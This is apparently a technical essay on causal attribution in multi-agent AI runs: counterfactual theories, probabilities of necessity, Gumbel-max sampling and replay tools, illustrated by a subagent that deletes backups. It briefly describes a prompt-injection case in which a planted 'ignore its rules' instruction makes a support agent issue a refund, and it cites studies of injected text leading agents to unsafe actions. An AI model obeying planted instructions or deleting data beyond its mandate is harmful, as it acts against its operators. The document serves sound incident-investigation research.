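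Halpern and Pearl (2005) reject the transitivity of causation in *Causes and Explanations*, where they discuss a patient named Billy. He gets treatment on Monday and therefore gets none on Tuesday, when a second dose would have killed him. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's omission, and the omission caused Billy to be alive on Wednesday. But Monday's treatment did not cause him to be alive, since he would have survived without it.

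In their work on database queries, Meliou and colleagues found that causation carries across an intermediate step if the first event is connected to the last only through that step. This condition is not enough for messages, which can vary in many ways at once, while a database row is either present or absent. The request for politeness could reach the subagent only through the task message, and the inference still failed.

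Following links back through a log is therefore a way of finding candidates. Cheney points out that the method is complete but unsound: it reaches every actual cause, but also things that were not causes. A cleverer rule for following links can't solve the problem in general. The linking rules Cheney examined always run fast, but deciding whether something is an actual cause is NP-hard even for yes-or-no variables, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general method. For a model with only a few texts, an engineer can check every combination, and the slow part is the reruns needed to find the equations.

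### Influence on how and when

All of these definitions depend on whether the subagent would have adopted the objective. A message might instead affect when the subagent adopts it, or in what form. Lewis's account from 2000 covers these cases. On this account, one event *influences* another if a substantial range of alterations to the first event, meaning versions that differ somewhat from the actual one but are not too far-fetched, would have led to outcomes that are not all the same.

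In Lewis's main example, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers obey the higher-ranking officer when orders conflict, so they advance because of the major. The but-for test cannot distinguish between the two officers' orders, since either order alone would have been enough. But if the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing.

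The overdetermined backup case may have the same hidden structure. Suppose the task message and the team's file both say to delete backups older than ninety days, and the subagent follows the message whenever the two conflict. If only the message had said thirty days, the subagent would have used thirty, but if only the file had said thirty, it would still have used ninety. On Lewis's account, the message influenced the objective and the file had little or no influence. Engineers can test for this by changing the number in each text separately. Deleting the texts one at a time would only show that neither was necessary.

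The Halpern-Pearl approach can give the same result with richer variables. If *M*, *S* and the objective each have a value in days instead of yes or no, changing *M* from ninety to thirty changes the objective. The message is therefore a but-for cause of the subagent's aiming at backups older than ninety days, and the file is not. The earlier model produced a tie because it could represent only whether an instruction was present.

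In terms of influence, the message about the dashboard can also be a cause, because it can affect when the subagent adopts the objective. If the dashboard shows the backups on its first page and the inventory lists them on its twentieth, the message made the subagent adopt the objective sooner. That can matter in an investigation if a person was due to check the run an hour later. A message might also determine whether the subagent plans to delete the backups at once or move them to cheaper storage first, even though it would have planned to get rid of them either way.

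The account's weakness is that it finds influence nearly everywhere. In one of Lewis's examples, a poison acts more slowly on a full stomach, so dinner influences the victim's death. Even a distant planet's gravity slightly alters the path of a thrown rock. Lewis replies that influence comes in degrees and that we may ignore negligible amounts. That reply works less well for agents, because a difference of one token can make their runs diverge. Lewis also considered only deterministic laws. When outputs are sampled, an investigator would have to compare the distribution of objectives under each wording of the message.

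Lewis agreed that influence is not transitive, and his explanation fits the politeness example well. The request could alter the message, but not in the ways that would have changed the objective. Lewis still wanted causation to be transitive, so he defined it as a chain of influences. Suppose a message forbids the subagent to delete anything, the subagent asks a policy agent whether that is right, and the policy agent replies that company rules require the deletion of old backups. On Lewis's view, the prohibition is a cause of the deletion that follows. Lewis admitted some ambivalence about such cases, but argued that historians reason the same way when they trace a defeat back to a move that backfired.

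*Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation* traces this commitment to Lewis's explanation of preemption, which used chains of dependence. A relation defined by such chains is automatically transitive. If we instead explain preemption by holding the right things fixed, as Halpern and Pearl do, we lose that reason to expect causation to be transitive.

### Compared with what?

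People who disagree about the source of an objective are sometimes answering different questions. Jonathan Schaffer argued in *Contrastive Causation* (2005) that causal claims have an implicit "rather than" on both sides: one thing rather than another caused one outcome rather than another. Lee and Bareinboim use this idea to explain how detailed a model's outcome variable should be. Someone who asks why a bottle shattered normally means why it shattered rather than didn't, so differences in how it shattered don't count.

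In the original backup example, suppose the engineers find that without the phrase, the subagent usually reports that old backups are expensive and stops, and that without the file, it usually deletes old logs instead. The phrase then explains why the subagent deleted backups rather than writing a report, and the file explains why it chose backups rather than logs. So an engineer who blames the orchestrator and another who blames the team's notes can both be right.

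The cause also needs a contrast. The phrase "fix what you can" made a difference compared with "report what you find", but it might have made none compared with "deal with whatever is driving the cost". An investigator who says the wording mattered should therefore give the alternative wording.

Lee and Bareinboim give a computing example in which the cause depends on how specific the question is. Alice sends a file to a server, and then Bob sends another. Under one policy the server keeps the first file, under another it keeps the last, and under a third it merges them. If the question is why the server holds this particular content, the cause is Alice under the first policy, Bob under the second and both under the third. If the question is why the server holds any file at all, Alice and Bob are both causes under every policy, because either file would have been enough. The same would apply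 to a subagent that receives two different cleanup instructions: the cause of its adopting some cleanup objective can differ from the cause of its adopting this particular one.

### Norms and defaults

Even with the contrast settled, people usually pick one cause instead of listing them all, and what they consider normal affects their choice. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser (2008), which Halpern and Hitchcock describe, a receptionist keeps pens on a desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Both acts were equally necessary for the problem, but on a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave an average of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused it and −1.2 to the same statement about the assistant.

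A replication by Sytsma, Livengood and Rose found a smaller difference, with ratings of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant on a scale from 1 to 7. When the rules allowed the professor to take pens too, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53. The assistant did the same thing in both versions, which suggests that people judge causes partly by comparing them with one another.

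Halpern and Hitchcock extend the 2005 definition by ranking possible situations by how normal they are. In their version, to show that something is a cause, we have to describe a situation in which the outcome doesn't occur and which is at least as normal as what actually happened. They then rank each cause by the most normal situation that qualifies. In the backup example, the situation for the phrase is a run in which the orchestrator leaves it out, and the situation for the file is a run in which the subagent never loads it. If company policy forbids open-ended instructions to agents that can delete data, the run without the phrase is more normal, and the phrase is the better candidate for "the" cause. If policy instead tells teams to keep guesses out of their notes, the file is the better candidate.

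The same approach explains why people seldom mention the model's dispositions. A fire needs oxygen, but we blame the match because oxygen is normally present. In a chamber that normally contains no oxygen, we would mention it. Engineers who have run the same model for a year will probably treat its tendencies as background. If someone had switched the subagent to a new model that morning, the engineers would suspect the model first, though the equations might be the same.

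The but-for test has a related problem with missing messages. If a sentence about the auditors would have prevented the deletion, then its absence was a cause, and so was the failure of each employee who could have written it. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a neighbour who fails to water some flowers. They find that some philosophers say omissions are never causes, some say they always are, some give them a secondary status, and some say it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Each view corresponds to a different ranking of what is normal. The last is the most practical for an incident report, since it singles out the colleague whose job was to pass on the auditors' request.

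Halpern and Hitchcock also argue that no definition based only on the equations could match people's judgements. Suppose a note forbids a subagent to touch live data, but nothing in its context would have led it to do so anyway. The live data survive, and few people would call the note a cause of that. Now suppose a subagent deletes backups after receiving two instructions, each enough to make it do so. People do want to call those instructions causes. Yet the equations for the two cases have the same form, because either the note or the lack of a reason to touch the live data was enough for the data to survive. The modified definition reduces the problem by making the note only part of a cause, but it still treats the two cases alike.

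*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies groups of agents that act in sequence on incomplete information. It describes cases in which the Halpern-Pearl definitions give strange results even after allowing for what is normal, because they don't fully account for how one agent's choice depends on earlier choices. In most of the paper's simulated 12-action games of Goofspiel, a card game, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition broke one of the paper's proposed requirements for at least two of the actions. The paper's alternative adds variables for the information each agent had when it acted. An orchestrator and its subagents also act in sequence, so a model of their run would need similar variables.

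### Does the verdict depend on the modeller?

If the cause of an objective depends partly on norms, a company could apparently change the cause by changing its policies. A software vendor might announce that users must list everything an agent should leave alone, and then claim that the user's silence caused the deletion. Halpern and Hitchcock expect this objection, and list the complaints that causation would become subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague.

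They reply that once someone has chosen suitable variables, there is an objectively correct set of equations describing what would happen under each intervention. Judging *actual* causation is a more specialised activity, in which people assign causal responsibility after the fact, and it does involve norms. They adopt Hitchcock and Knobe's (2009) argument that the purpose of such judgements is to identify a good place to intervene. Norms are then relevant because it generally makes more sense to correct the professor who broke the rule than the assistant who followed it.

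Not everyone accepts this division. Lewis called selecting one cause from among many "invidious discrimination" and thought a theory of causation could ignore it. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) agrees that normality affects causal judgements but argues for representing norms separately. Separating what is permitted from what is usual would help with agents. If orchestrators routinely write open-ended instructions in breach of company policy, those instructions are normal in the sense of being usual, even though they are not permitted.

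The reply answers the worry about norms fairly convincingly. The vendor and the user can agree on the result of every rerun and still argue about who should have done what. The vendor's policy does not change what the subagent would have done with a different message, and the user can challenge the policy as unreasonable. An investigator can first publish the results of the interventions, then name the norm used to pick out one cause.

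The choice of variables is a harder problem, because it affects the verdict before any norms are applied. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. The table makes the same changes of variables in the case where the message and the file both contain the order to delete, using the modified definition throughout.

| Variables in the model | The message | The file |
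|---|---|---|
| **The two instructions and the objective** | part of a cause | part of a cause |
| **Also: "message alone", "file alone" and "both together"** | a cause | a cause |
| **Also: only "file alone"** | a cause | not a cause |

In the second row, we can hold "message alone" and "file alone" at their actual value of 0. Removing either instruction then makes "both together" 0 as well, and the subagent doesn't adopt the objective. In the third row, the file can act only when the message is absent, so the equations are those of the preemption case, with the file in place of the scheduled job. Adding one variable has changed the result from a tie between the two instructions to one in which only the message is a cause.

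Halpern defends this as a feature, since including a variable for the mechanism shows that we care how the outcome came about. But the variable also has to stand for something real. With the scheduled job, *J* stands for whether the job sent its instruction, which anyone can look up. With two sentences in one context, "file alone" would have to stand for something in the model's computation that engineers could find and change. Without evidence that it exists, they should stay with the first row and say that each instruction was part of the cause.

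The reply also assumes that someone can find the correct equations. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that when agents behave randomly, several sets of equations can fit the same probabilities but give different answers about what would have happened in a particular run. The engineers in the backup example have only rates. *D* = min(*P*, *F*) simplifies those rates, since 20% of the reruns without the phrase still ended in the same objective.

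## What would have happened in a single run

When the phrase "fix what you can" is removed, 20% of reruns with the team's file still end in deletion, so the run that upset the user might have ended in deletion even without the phrase.

For a deterministic program, one rerun without the phrase would show whether the phrase changed the result. A model samples its output, so there are two separate questions. The first is whether the phrase makes the objective appear more often over many runs. The phrase's *average effect* is the difference between the rates with and without it, here 80% minus 20%, or 60 percentage points. The second is what this particular run would have done without the phrase, which is called the *single-run counterfactual*.

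Courts have long had to deal with both general and specific causal claims. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, describe a 2014 lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and also that it had caused theirs. The court found the general claim unproven for three lower doses and left it open for the highest, 80 milligrams. In the two test cases, it found that the women could not show that Lipitor had caused their diabetes.

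Dawid and Musio point out that a causal claim about a single case is peculiar because no event is unknown. If a woman took a drug and developed diabetes, the only uncertainty is whether the drug caused the diabetes. An investigator with a complete trace of an agent's run is in the same position. Dawid and Musio argue that predicting a drug's effects doesn't require counterfactuals, but a claim about one patient does. They add that more data can make the answer less arbitrary but generally can't remove the arbitrariness.

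### The probability of necessity

In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) define the *probability of necessity* as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both the cause and the outcome occurred. This is a probabilistic version of the but-for test, and it has the same problem with overdetermination.

Suppose each run, with its particular random draws, is one of four kinds: the subagent would delete backups whether or not it saw the phrase, only if it saw it, only if it didn't, or in neither case. In the reruns, 80 runs in 100 end in deletion with the phrase and 20 in 100 without it. Because each rerun either has the phrase or lacks it, these rates don't show how many runs would end in deletion both with and without it. The table gives three possibilities that fit the observed rates equally well.

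| Link between the two cases | Deletes either way | Only with the phrase | Only without it | Neither | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monotone** | 20 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| **Independent** | 16 | 64 | 4 | 16 | 64/80 = 0.80 |
| **Opposed** | 0 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80/80 = 1 |

With a *monotone* link, adding the phrase never prevents a deletion, so all 20 runs that delete without it also delete with it. With independent noise, whether a run deletes without the phrase is unrelated to whether it deletes with it, so 80% of those 20 runs also delete with the phrase. With an opposed link, none of those 20 runs delete with the phrase, so the phrase was necessary every time the subagent deleted backups after reading it.

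If *p* is the rate with the phrase and *q* the rate without it, the general bounds are:

max(0, *p* − *q*)/*p* ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *q*)/*p*

For 0.8 and 0.2, the bounds are 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and 0.8/0.8 = 1. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) still starts from their bounds and tightens them with extra knowledge about how the variables are connected.

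When the phrase raises the rate, the lower bound equals 1 minus *q*/*p*. A cause that more than doubles the rate was therefore more likely than not necessary in a given case, and Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this threshold. The phrase and the file each quadruple the rate, so each was necessary with a probability of at least 0.75. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so they can't be shares of a single total.

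The average effect can be a poor guide to a single run. If the deletion rate were 50% both with and without the phrase, the average effect would be zero, but the bounds would be 0 and 1. The phrase might have made no difference in any run, or it might have determined the outcome of every run, causing deletion in half and preventing it in the other half.

The bounds hold only if there is no confounding, a condition that Tian and Pearl call *exogeneity*. The deletion rate among runs that happened to have the phrase must equal the rate that would result from putting it in, and the rate among runs without the phrase must equal the rate that would result from leaving it out. Reruns from one saved context meet this condition because the engineers decide which ones get the phrase. The reruns must also use the same version of the model as the original run, or their rates will describe a different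 agent.

Old logs may not meet this condition. Suppose half of a company's past runs had the phrase, and the subagent deleted backups in 80% of those runs and 10% of the others. The formula then gives a lower bound of 0.875. But perhaps orchestrators wrote the phrase mainly for messy accounts, where a subagent is more likely to delete backups even without it. If engineers repeated all the runs without the phrase and 20% ended in deletion, the rate for the runs that originally had the phrase would be 30%, since the others would stay at 10%. The lower bound would fall to (0.8 − 0.3)/0.8, or 0.625.

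### The Gumbel-max model

To get a single number, someone has to specify how the same random draws would have acted on different probabilities. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a way to do this for choices among any number of options. It starts from a known method of sampling:

1. For each option, draw a number *u* evenly from between 0 and 1 and compute *g* = −log(−log *u*). The results follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.
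2. Add each option's *g* to the logarithm of its probability.
3. Choose the option with the highest total.

Over many draws, each option comes up in proportion to its probability. All the randomness is in the values of *g*, so to find out what would have happened with different probabilities, we keep those values and choose again using the new probabilities.

We can apply this to the backup example if we treat adopting an objective as a single choice between "delete" and "other". With the phrase, the subagent chooses "delete" when log 0.8 + *g*(delete) is greater than log 0.2 + *g*(other), that is, when *g*(delete) − *g*(other) exceeds −1.39. Without the phrase, the same difference must exceed +1.39. Any draws that lead to deletion without the phrase therefore also lead to it with the phrase, so the link is monotone and the probability of necessity is 0.75.

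This is an example of what Oberst and Sontag call *counterfactual stability*, which means that the observed option can be replaced only by one whose probability has grown by a larger factor. They find this property intuitive and prove that it implies monotonicity when there are two options. They acknowledge that no data can distinguish the Gumbel-max mechanism from others that produce the same probabilities. The figure of 0.75 comes from the choice of mechanism, and the reruns would look the same if the true figure were 1.

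Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues applied the model to text in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024). Their software saves the state of the random number generator at every token, so it can recreate the same noise after an edit. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a magic island and ends up alone. The researchers changed the name to Maeve in the opening sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, it followed the first version for several lines, but then ended with Maeve reunited with a lost love. Across 4,000 such edits to answers from two models, reusing the noise kept the new text closer to the original.

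An investigator will rarely have the saved noise. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) showed how to sample noise that could have produced the observed text, provided the model's scores are available. At each position, they draw a total for the chosen token, then draw lower totals for all the others. They used this method to study what sentences a model would have written if someone had edited it. After an edit that changed the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome, one sentence also had a new founder and a different founding date.

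Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel-max model partly by pointing out that psychologists have described human choices in a similar way since 1927. They also consider samplers that add independent noise from one distribution to each option's score and pick the option with the highest total. They prove that when there are more than two options, only Gumbel noise gives a language model's probabilities. But a sampler doesn't have to work by adding noise to scores.

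*Gumbel Machine* (2026) extends the method to generate altered versions of student writing, and *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) extends it to an agent acting in an environment, to estimate what a differently worded request would have led to. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) argues that the method always makes the observed token more likely, which can make it harder to keep the meaning consistent. This matters for objectives because a subagent can express the same aim in many different words.

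The figure of 0.75 is also less certain for a real run than the two-option calculation suggests, because stability applies to each token and an objective may emerge over hundreds of tokens. Once the versions with and without the phrase diverge, the same noise acts on different texts, so the figure for the whole run could lie anywhere within the bounds.

The environment would have responded differently too. Oberst and Sontag tested their method on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. About 10% of the patients died but, according to the method, would most likely have lived under a new treatment policy. In the case they examined, the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The learned model of the patients could not account for this because it did not include glucose. To know what a subagent would have done without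 the phrase, engineers similarly need a copy of the storage account that responds as the real one would have.

### Whether there is a fact to find

On one view, each run belongs to one of the four kinds, and the bounds reflect our uncertainty about which one. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) explicitly adopts the premise behind this view, that the outcome with the cause and the outcome without it both exist even before anyone sets the cause. The user's question then has a definite answer, but we can't learn it from rates, because an experiment shows only one of the two outcomes for any run.

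Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, instead treats the draw of each token as truly random. On this view, the actual run is no evidence of what the model would have produced from a different prompt. The counterfactual is a fresh run without the phrase, which has an 80% chance of ending in something other than deletion. This is the same number as in the independent row of the table, but here it describes chance rather than ignorance, because there is no fact about what the subagent would have drawn.

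Beckers thinks the Gumbel-max model adds a bias towards outputs close to the original. This bias helps when someone wants to edit a story and keep most of it, but it makes it harder to explain an output, where the aim is to find a small change to the prompt that would have led to a quite different one. In the backup example, the bias lowers the probability of necessity from 0.80 to 0.75.

The Gumbel-max model can also favour some alternatives for no apparent reason. In one of Beckers's examples, three options have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the middle one comes up. A different prompt would have given them probabilities of 0.4, 0 and 0.6. A fresh run with that prompt has a 60% chance of producing the third option. The model gives a 65% chance that the original run would have produced it under that prompt, although nothing about the actual draw seems to support the increase.

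The obvious objection to Beckers is that a pseudo-random generator isn't truly random, since it produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. If the engineers had saved the seed, it seems they could rerun the subagent with the same seed but without the phrase and see what would have happened.

### What a saved seed can settle

Chatzi and colleagues point out that reusing a random seed is not enough if the edit comes partway through an output, because the new input has a different number of tokens and the random draws no longer line up. They therefore save the random number generator's state at each step.

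A more serious problem remains when the draws do line up. Consider a sampler that draws one number between 0 and 1. It lays the options end to end along a line, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the option where the number falls. Suppose the saved number is 0.1, and we again treat the objective as a single choice.

If the sampler always puts "delete" first, that option covers 0 to 0.8 with the phrase and 0 to 0.2 without it. The saved number, 0.1, falls in both ranges, so the subagent deletes the backups either way and the phrase was not necessary. If the sampler instead puts the most probable option first, "delete" still covers 0 to 0.8 with the phrase, but without it "other" covers that range. The same 0.1 then selects "other", so the phrase was necessary. The model, the context, the probabilities and the saved number are the same in both cases. Over many runs, the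 fixed order produces the monotone row of the table and the sorted order produces the opposed row.

Chatzi and colleagues found that when they replaced Gumbel-max with a fixed-order sampler, the same Llama model's counterfactual texts differed more from the originals.

The best argument for using the seed is that a particular company did use a particular sampler. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, works by the Gumbel-max method. For a subagent that ran on this sampler, the Gumbel-max answer would describe the actual program rather than an arbitrary assumption. The paper also reports that running different models on the same noise reduced the number of samples needed to compare them by up to 75%. Sharing the noise changes how the models'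 outputs are paired, but not how often each model produces a given output.

A saved seed can therefore show what this piece of software would have produced without the phrase, but it is a poor way to decide whether the phrase mattered. Two companies could run the same model on the same context, get the same deletion and reach opposite conclusions because their samplers order the options differently. Beckers similarly points out that if a sampler takes its seed from the clock, what the model would have produced from another prompt could differ between Tuesday and Wednesday. For a sampled choice, it is more sensible to say that the phrase raised the chance of deletion from 20% to 80%, and that nothing about the phrase determines what the draw would have been without it.

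In the backup example, the disagreement has little practical effect, because every answer from 0.75 to 1 means the phrase was more likely than not necessary. It would matter more if the rate without the phrase were 50%. The bounds would then be 0.375 and 0.625. The Gumbel-max model would give 0.375 for a single two-way choice, and a fresh run would give 0.5. If an investigator reported only one of those figures, the conclusion would depend on which model they chose.

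## Testing influence by changing the history and running again

The deletion rates in the backup example came from hypothetical reruns. A *rerun* continues an agent from a recorded point, with its history unchanged or deliberately altered. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups built tools for this, mostly to find out why agents fail at tasks. Engineers could use the same tools to find out where an objective came from, but would have to measure something different.

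### Drawing one decision again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) starts with the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call issued the refund, but the agent had decided on it one step earlier, so an investigator who blames the call has picked the wrong step.

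Shah treats a run as a structural causal model. At step *k* the model samples an action *a*ₖ given its context *s*ₖ, and the environment returns an observation *o*ₖ. At the end, a function that the investigator supplies gives the run an outcome score between 0 and 1. The software offers five interventions on a step:

1. **Resample:** draw the action again from the same model with the same context.
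2. **Action:** force a chosen action.
3. **Observation:** replace what the tool returned.
4. **Context:** edit the history at that step.
5. **Policy:** use a different model from that step on.

After any of these changes, the agent makes all its later decisions afresh. The software repeats the continuation many times and reports how often the bad outcome occurs, with a confidence interval to allow for the limited number of runs.

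Resampling a step changes only the random draw, so it shows whether the outcome was still open at that step. Suppose the subagent in the backup example lists some folders at step 1, adopts the objective of deleting old backups at step 2 and runs the deletion command at step 3. Suppose also that the folder listing doesn't affect the objective. Resampling either step 1 or step 2 then leads to deletion in 80% of reruns, and resampling step 3 leads to it in 100%. The original run ended in deletion, so the effect is 20 percentage points for each of the first two steps and zero for the third.

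Step 1 seems to matter as much as step 2 because resampling a step also resamples everything after it. Reruns from step 1 sometimes avoid deletion only because step 2 comes out differently. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, the last point where a new decision still changes the outcome. Shah calls this the *point of commitment*, and in the example it is step 2.

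The answer can depend on how many reruns the investigator does. If the subagent has a 2% chance of backing out just before it runs the command, an investigator who does twenty reruns will probably miss this, and the rule will pick step 2. With a thousand reruns, the investigator would detect it, and the rule would pick step 3.

Resampling also can't detect a cause that makes a decision certain. If the phrase and the file together led to deletion in every rerun, resampling would show no effect at any step, even though removing either text would have changed the outcome. An investigator has to edit the context to find out which text mattered.

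Shah has validated the method only on two synthetic models with known answers. In one, the outcome depended on the middle step of three, and the method identified it. In the other, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. Shah divided the effect using Shapley values, a way of sharing credit among factors that act together, and got shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for a third. The shares added up to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91, while resampling one step at a time gave effects that added up to more than the total. Shah has not tested the method on real agents with known causes, and the demonstrations use mock tools because a rerun with real ones could issue a second refund.

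### Causes and companions of failure

Many published explanations of agent failures come from a person or a language model reading finished traces and naming what went wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that such labels can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. It mentions MAST, a list of 14 failure types drawn from 150 traces, whose creators report that verification failures are frequent even in successful runs.

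Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied a collection of tests in which harmful text reached agents through different kinds of material, and asked which kind led to the most unsafe actions. Responses from services carried the text in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but the tests' designers had also used them in 84.6% of the classified test cases. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service responses, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data therefore don't show that the kind of material made any difference.

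Their remedy is to restore the agent at a recorded point, change only the part of the history that the explanation blames, and let the agent continue. They describe four kinds of change:

- **Healed history:** repair an earlier error, or substitute a correct history.
- **Provenance swap:** keep the words the same but attribute them to a different source.
- **Placebo history:** substitute inert or idealised text with the same length and number of turns.
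- **Counterfactual injection:** insert an error, an outdated value or a summary where there was none.

In the backup example, engineers could correct the team's note about old backups, present it as a message from the user, replace it with an equally long note about holiday cover, or add it to a run that never had it. The holiday note is a useful control because deleting the original would also shorten the context, which might itself affect the subagent.

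Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which models played repeated social dilemmas, games where each player gains by letting the others cooperate. Replacing rounds of an 80-round record with invented cooperative ones raised one model's rate of cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%. The record's length stayed the same, so it can't explain the change. Weaker models' behavior changed less.

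### The displayed source is itself a cause

Chat software labels each message with a role, such as system, user or tool, and the model receives the label with the text. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how much the label matters. They gave models maths and logic problems and planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's own written reasoning. They then asked the model to check its work, in some conditions after showing it the same claim again as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in a block of system memory.

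Chen and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and problem type. In ten of them, at least one outside label made the model significantly more likely to name the claim and reject it. The most effective label in each of those ten raised the rate by between 23 and 93 percentage points. The largest increase was for Llama-3.3-70B on ordering puzzles. It never rejected the claim when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, but rejected it 93% of the time when a user seemed to have made it.

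The outside label always came with an extra copy of the claim, so the repetition might have caused the effect. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning, which added only 6.7 points. They also separated the effect of the label from the effect of setting the claim apart. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim in 17% of cases with no extra copy, 40% with a copy inside neutral tags and 70% with a copy in the memory block.

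The experiment had only 30 problems per combination, and Chen and colleagues selected problems on which the model had failed to correct the claim unprompted. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Final answers barely changed, because the models often recalculated correctly without mentioning the error.

A second test is more relevant to objectives because it measured whether the model adopted a claim. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim from its own reasoning about 83% of the time, but adopted an identical claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory block as true, without checking it, raised the rate for outside claims to 70%.

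The apparent source of a text therefore affects what a model does with it. The team's sentence about old backups might raise the deletion rate by more or less than 60 points if it arrived in a tool's output instead of a project file. An engineer who moves a sentence changes its apparent source as well as its position.

This also limits what a lineage record can explain. Suppose an orchestrator finds advice on a web page and copies it into a task message. A good record traces the advice back to the web page, but the subagent received it as an instruction from the orchestrator. The orchestrator may matter more to the subagent's objective than the web page does.

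### Direct and total effects

An event can influence an agent both through what the agent later reads about it and by changing the agent's environment. Suppose the subagent deleted an index file by mistake, and its history contains the resulting error message. If engineers remove the message but leave the index missing, they measure the *direct effect* of showing the agent the error. To measure the *total effect* of the mistake, they have to restart from before it happened, or repair the index as well as the history.

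Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that the first test can put the agent in a situation that would never arise on its own, with a clean history but damaged files. The agent's response to that mismatch may be weak evidence about the original run.

Changes to the world can have large effects of their own. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct state each time, but 36.5% when each agent inherited the code left by earlier work.

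In the backup example, the team's note can influence the subagent directly and through the orchestrator, which may have read it before writing the task message. If engineers remove the note from the subagent's context but keep the message, the deletion rate falls from 80% to 20%, so the direct effect is 60 percentage points. If they instead delete the note before the orchestrator starts, the orchestrator might write "fix what you can" in only half of its runs (another invented figure). The deletion rate would then be 12.5%, the average of 20% with that phrase and 5% without it, so the total effect would be 67.5 points.

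Both figures are correct. The direct effect matters for deciding whether to hide the file from subagents, and the total effect matters for deciding whether to keep the note at all. The direct effect also depends on what the engineers hold fixed. If they hold the message fixed without the phrase, removing the file lowers the deletion rate by only 15 points.

Shah's method measures total effects, because the agent makes every later decision again. Shah suggests that using the same random noise in both versions of a run could isolate direct effects, but points out that this is hard once the two contexts diverge.

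### Whether a restored run matches the original

All of these tests assume that the restored agent is in the same situation as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that copies restored from the same snapshot can behave alike even when the restoration is wrong, so checking that the copies agree is not enough to confirm this assumption.

They used a test environment in which tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. They replaced the model with a fixed program with the right answers built in, so that only the tools could vary. They saved 24 states and restored five identical copies of each, starting every copy with the same random seed. The copies matched one another in all 24 states, but they diverged from the original, uninterrupted run in 9 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 states at the 20% rate.

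The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator that decided when tools failed. Every copy therefore began at the same wrong position, so comparing the copies with one another couldn't reveal the omission. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position too, the copies matched the original in all 24 states.

The final grade never changed in this test, because the program retried each failed call until it worked. It is also unclear how much such differences would affect a real model. An objective might change more easily than a final grade, though, if a tool call that fails at a particular moment leads the agent to try something else.

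Pakhomov and Nijkamp also re-sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched. All 34 calls matched on a system they controlled. Estimating rates doesn't require exact replay, but unedited reruns must produce each outcome about as often as the original setup would. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reported measurement of how often restored runs agreed with original runs for any of the replay methods they examined, including Shah's.

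Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did check their restorations. They rebuilt a coding agent's state by rerunning its recorded commands, and compared each new output and set of changed files with the original. They ignored harmless differences such as timestamps, but discarded a run at the first other mismatch. About 73% of the runs passed. The discarded runs had printed values that vary between executions, so the remaining runs may be more predictable than usual.

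### Finding the faulty step by reading the log

Reruns take a lot of computation. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) point out in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* that the computation needed to test a whole trace is proportional to the number of events multiplied by the number of interventions and the number of repetitions. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations for each failed run. Many researchers have therefore tried having a language model identify the faulty step from the log alone.

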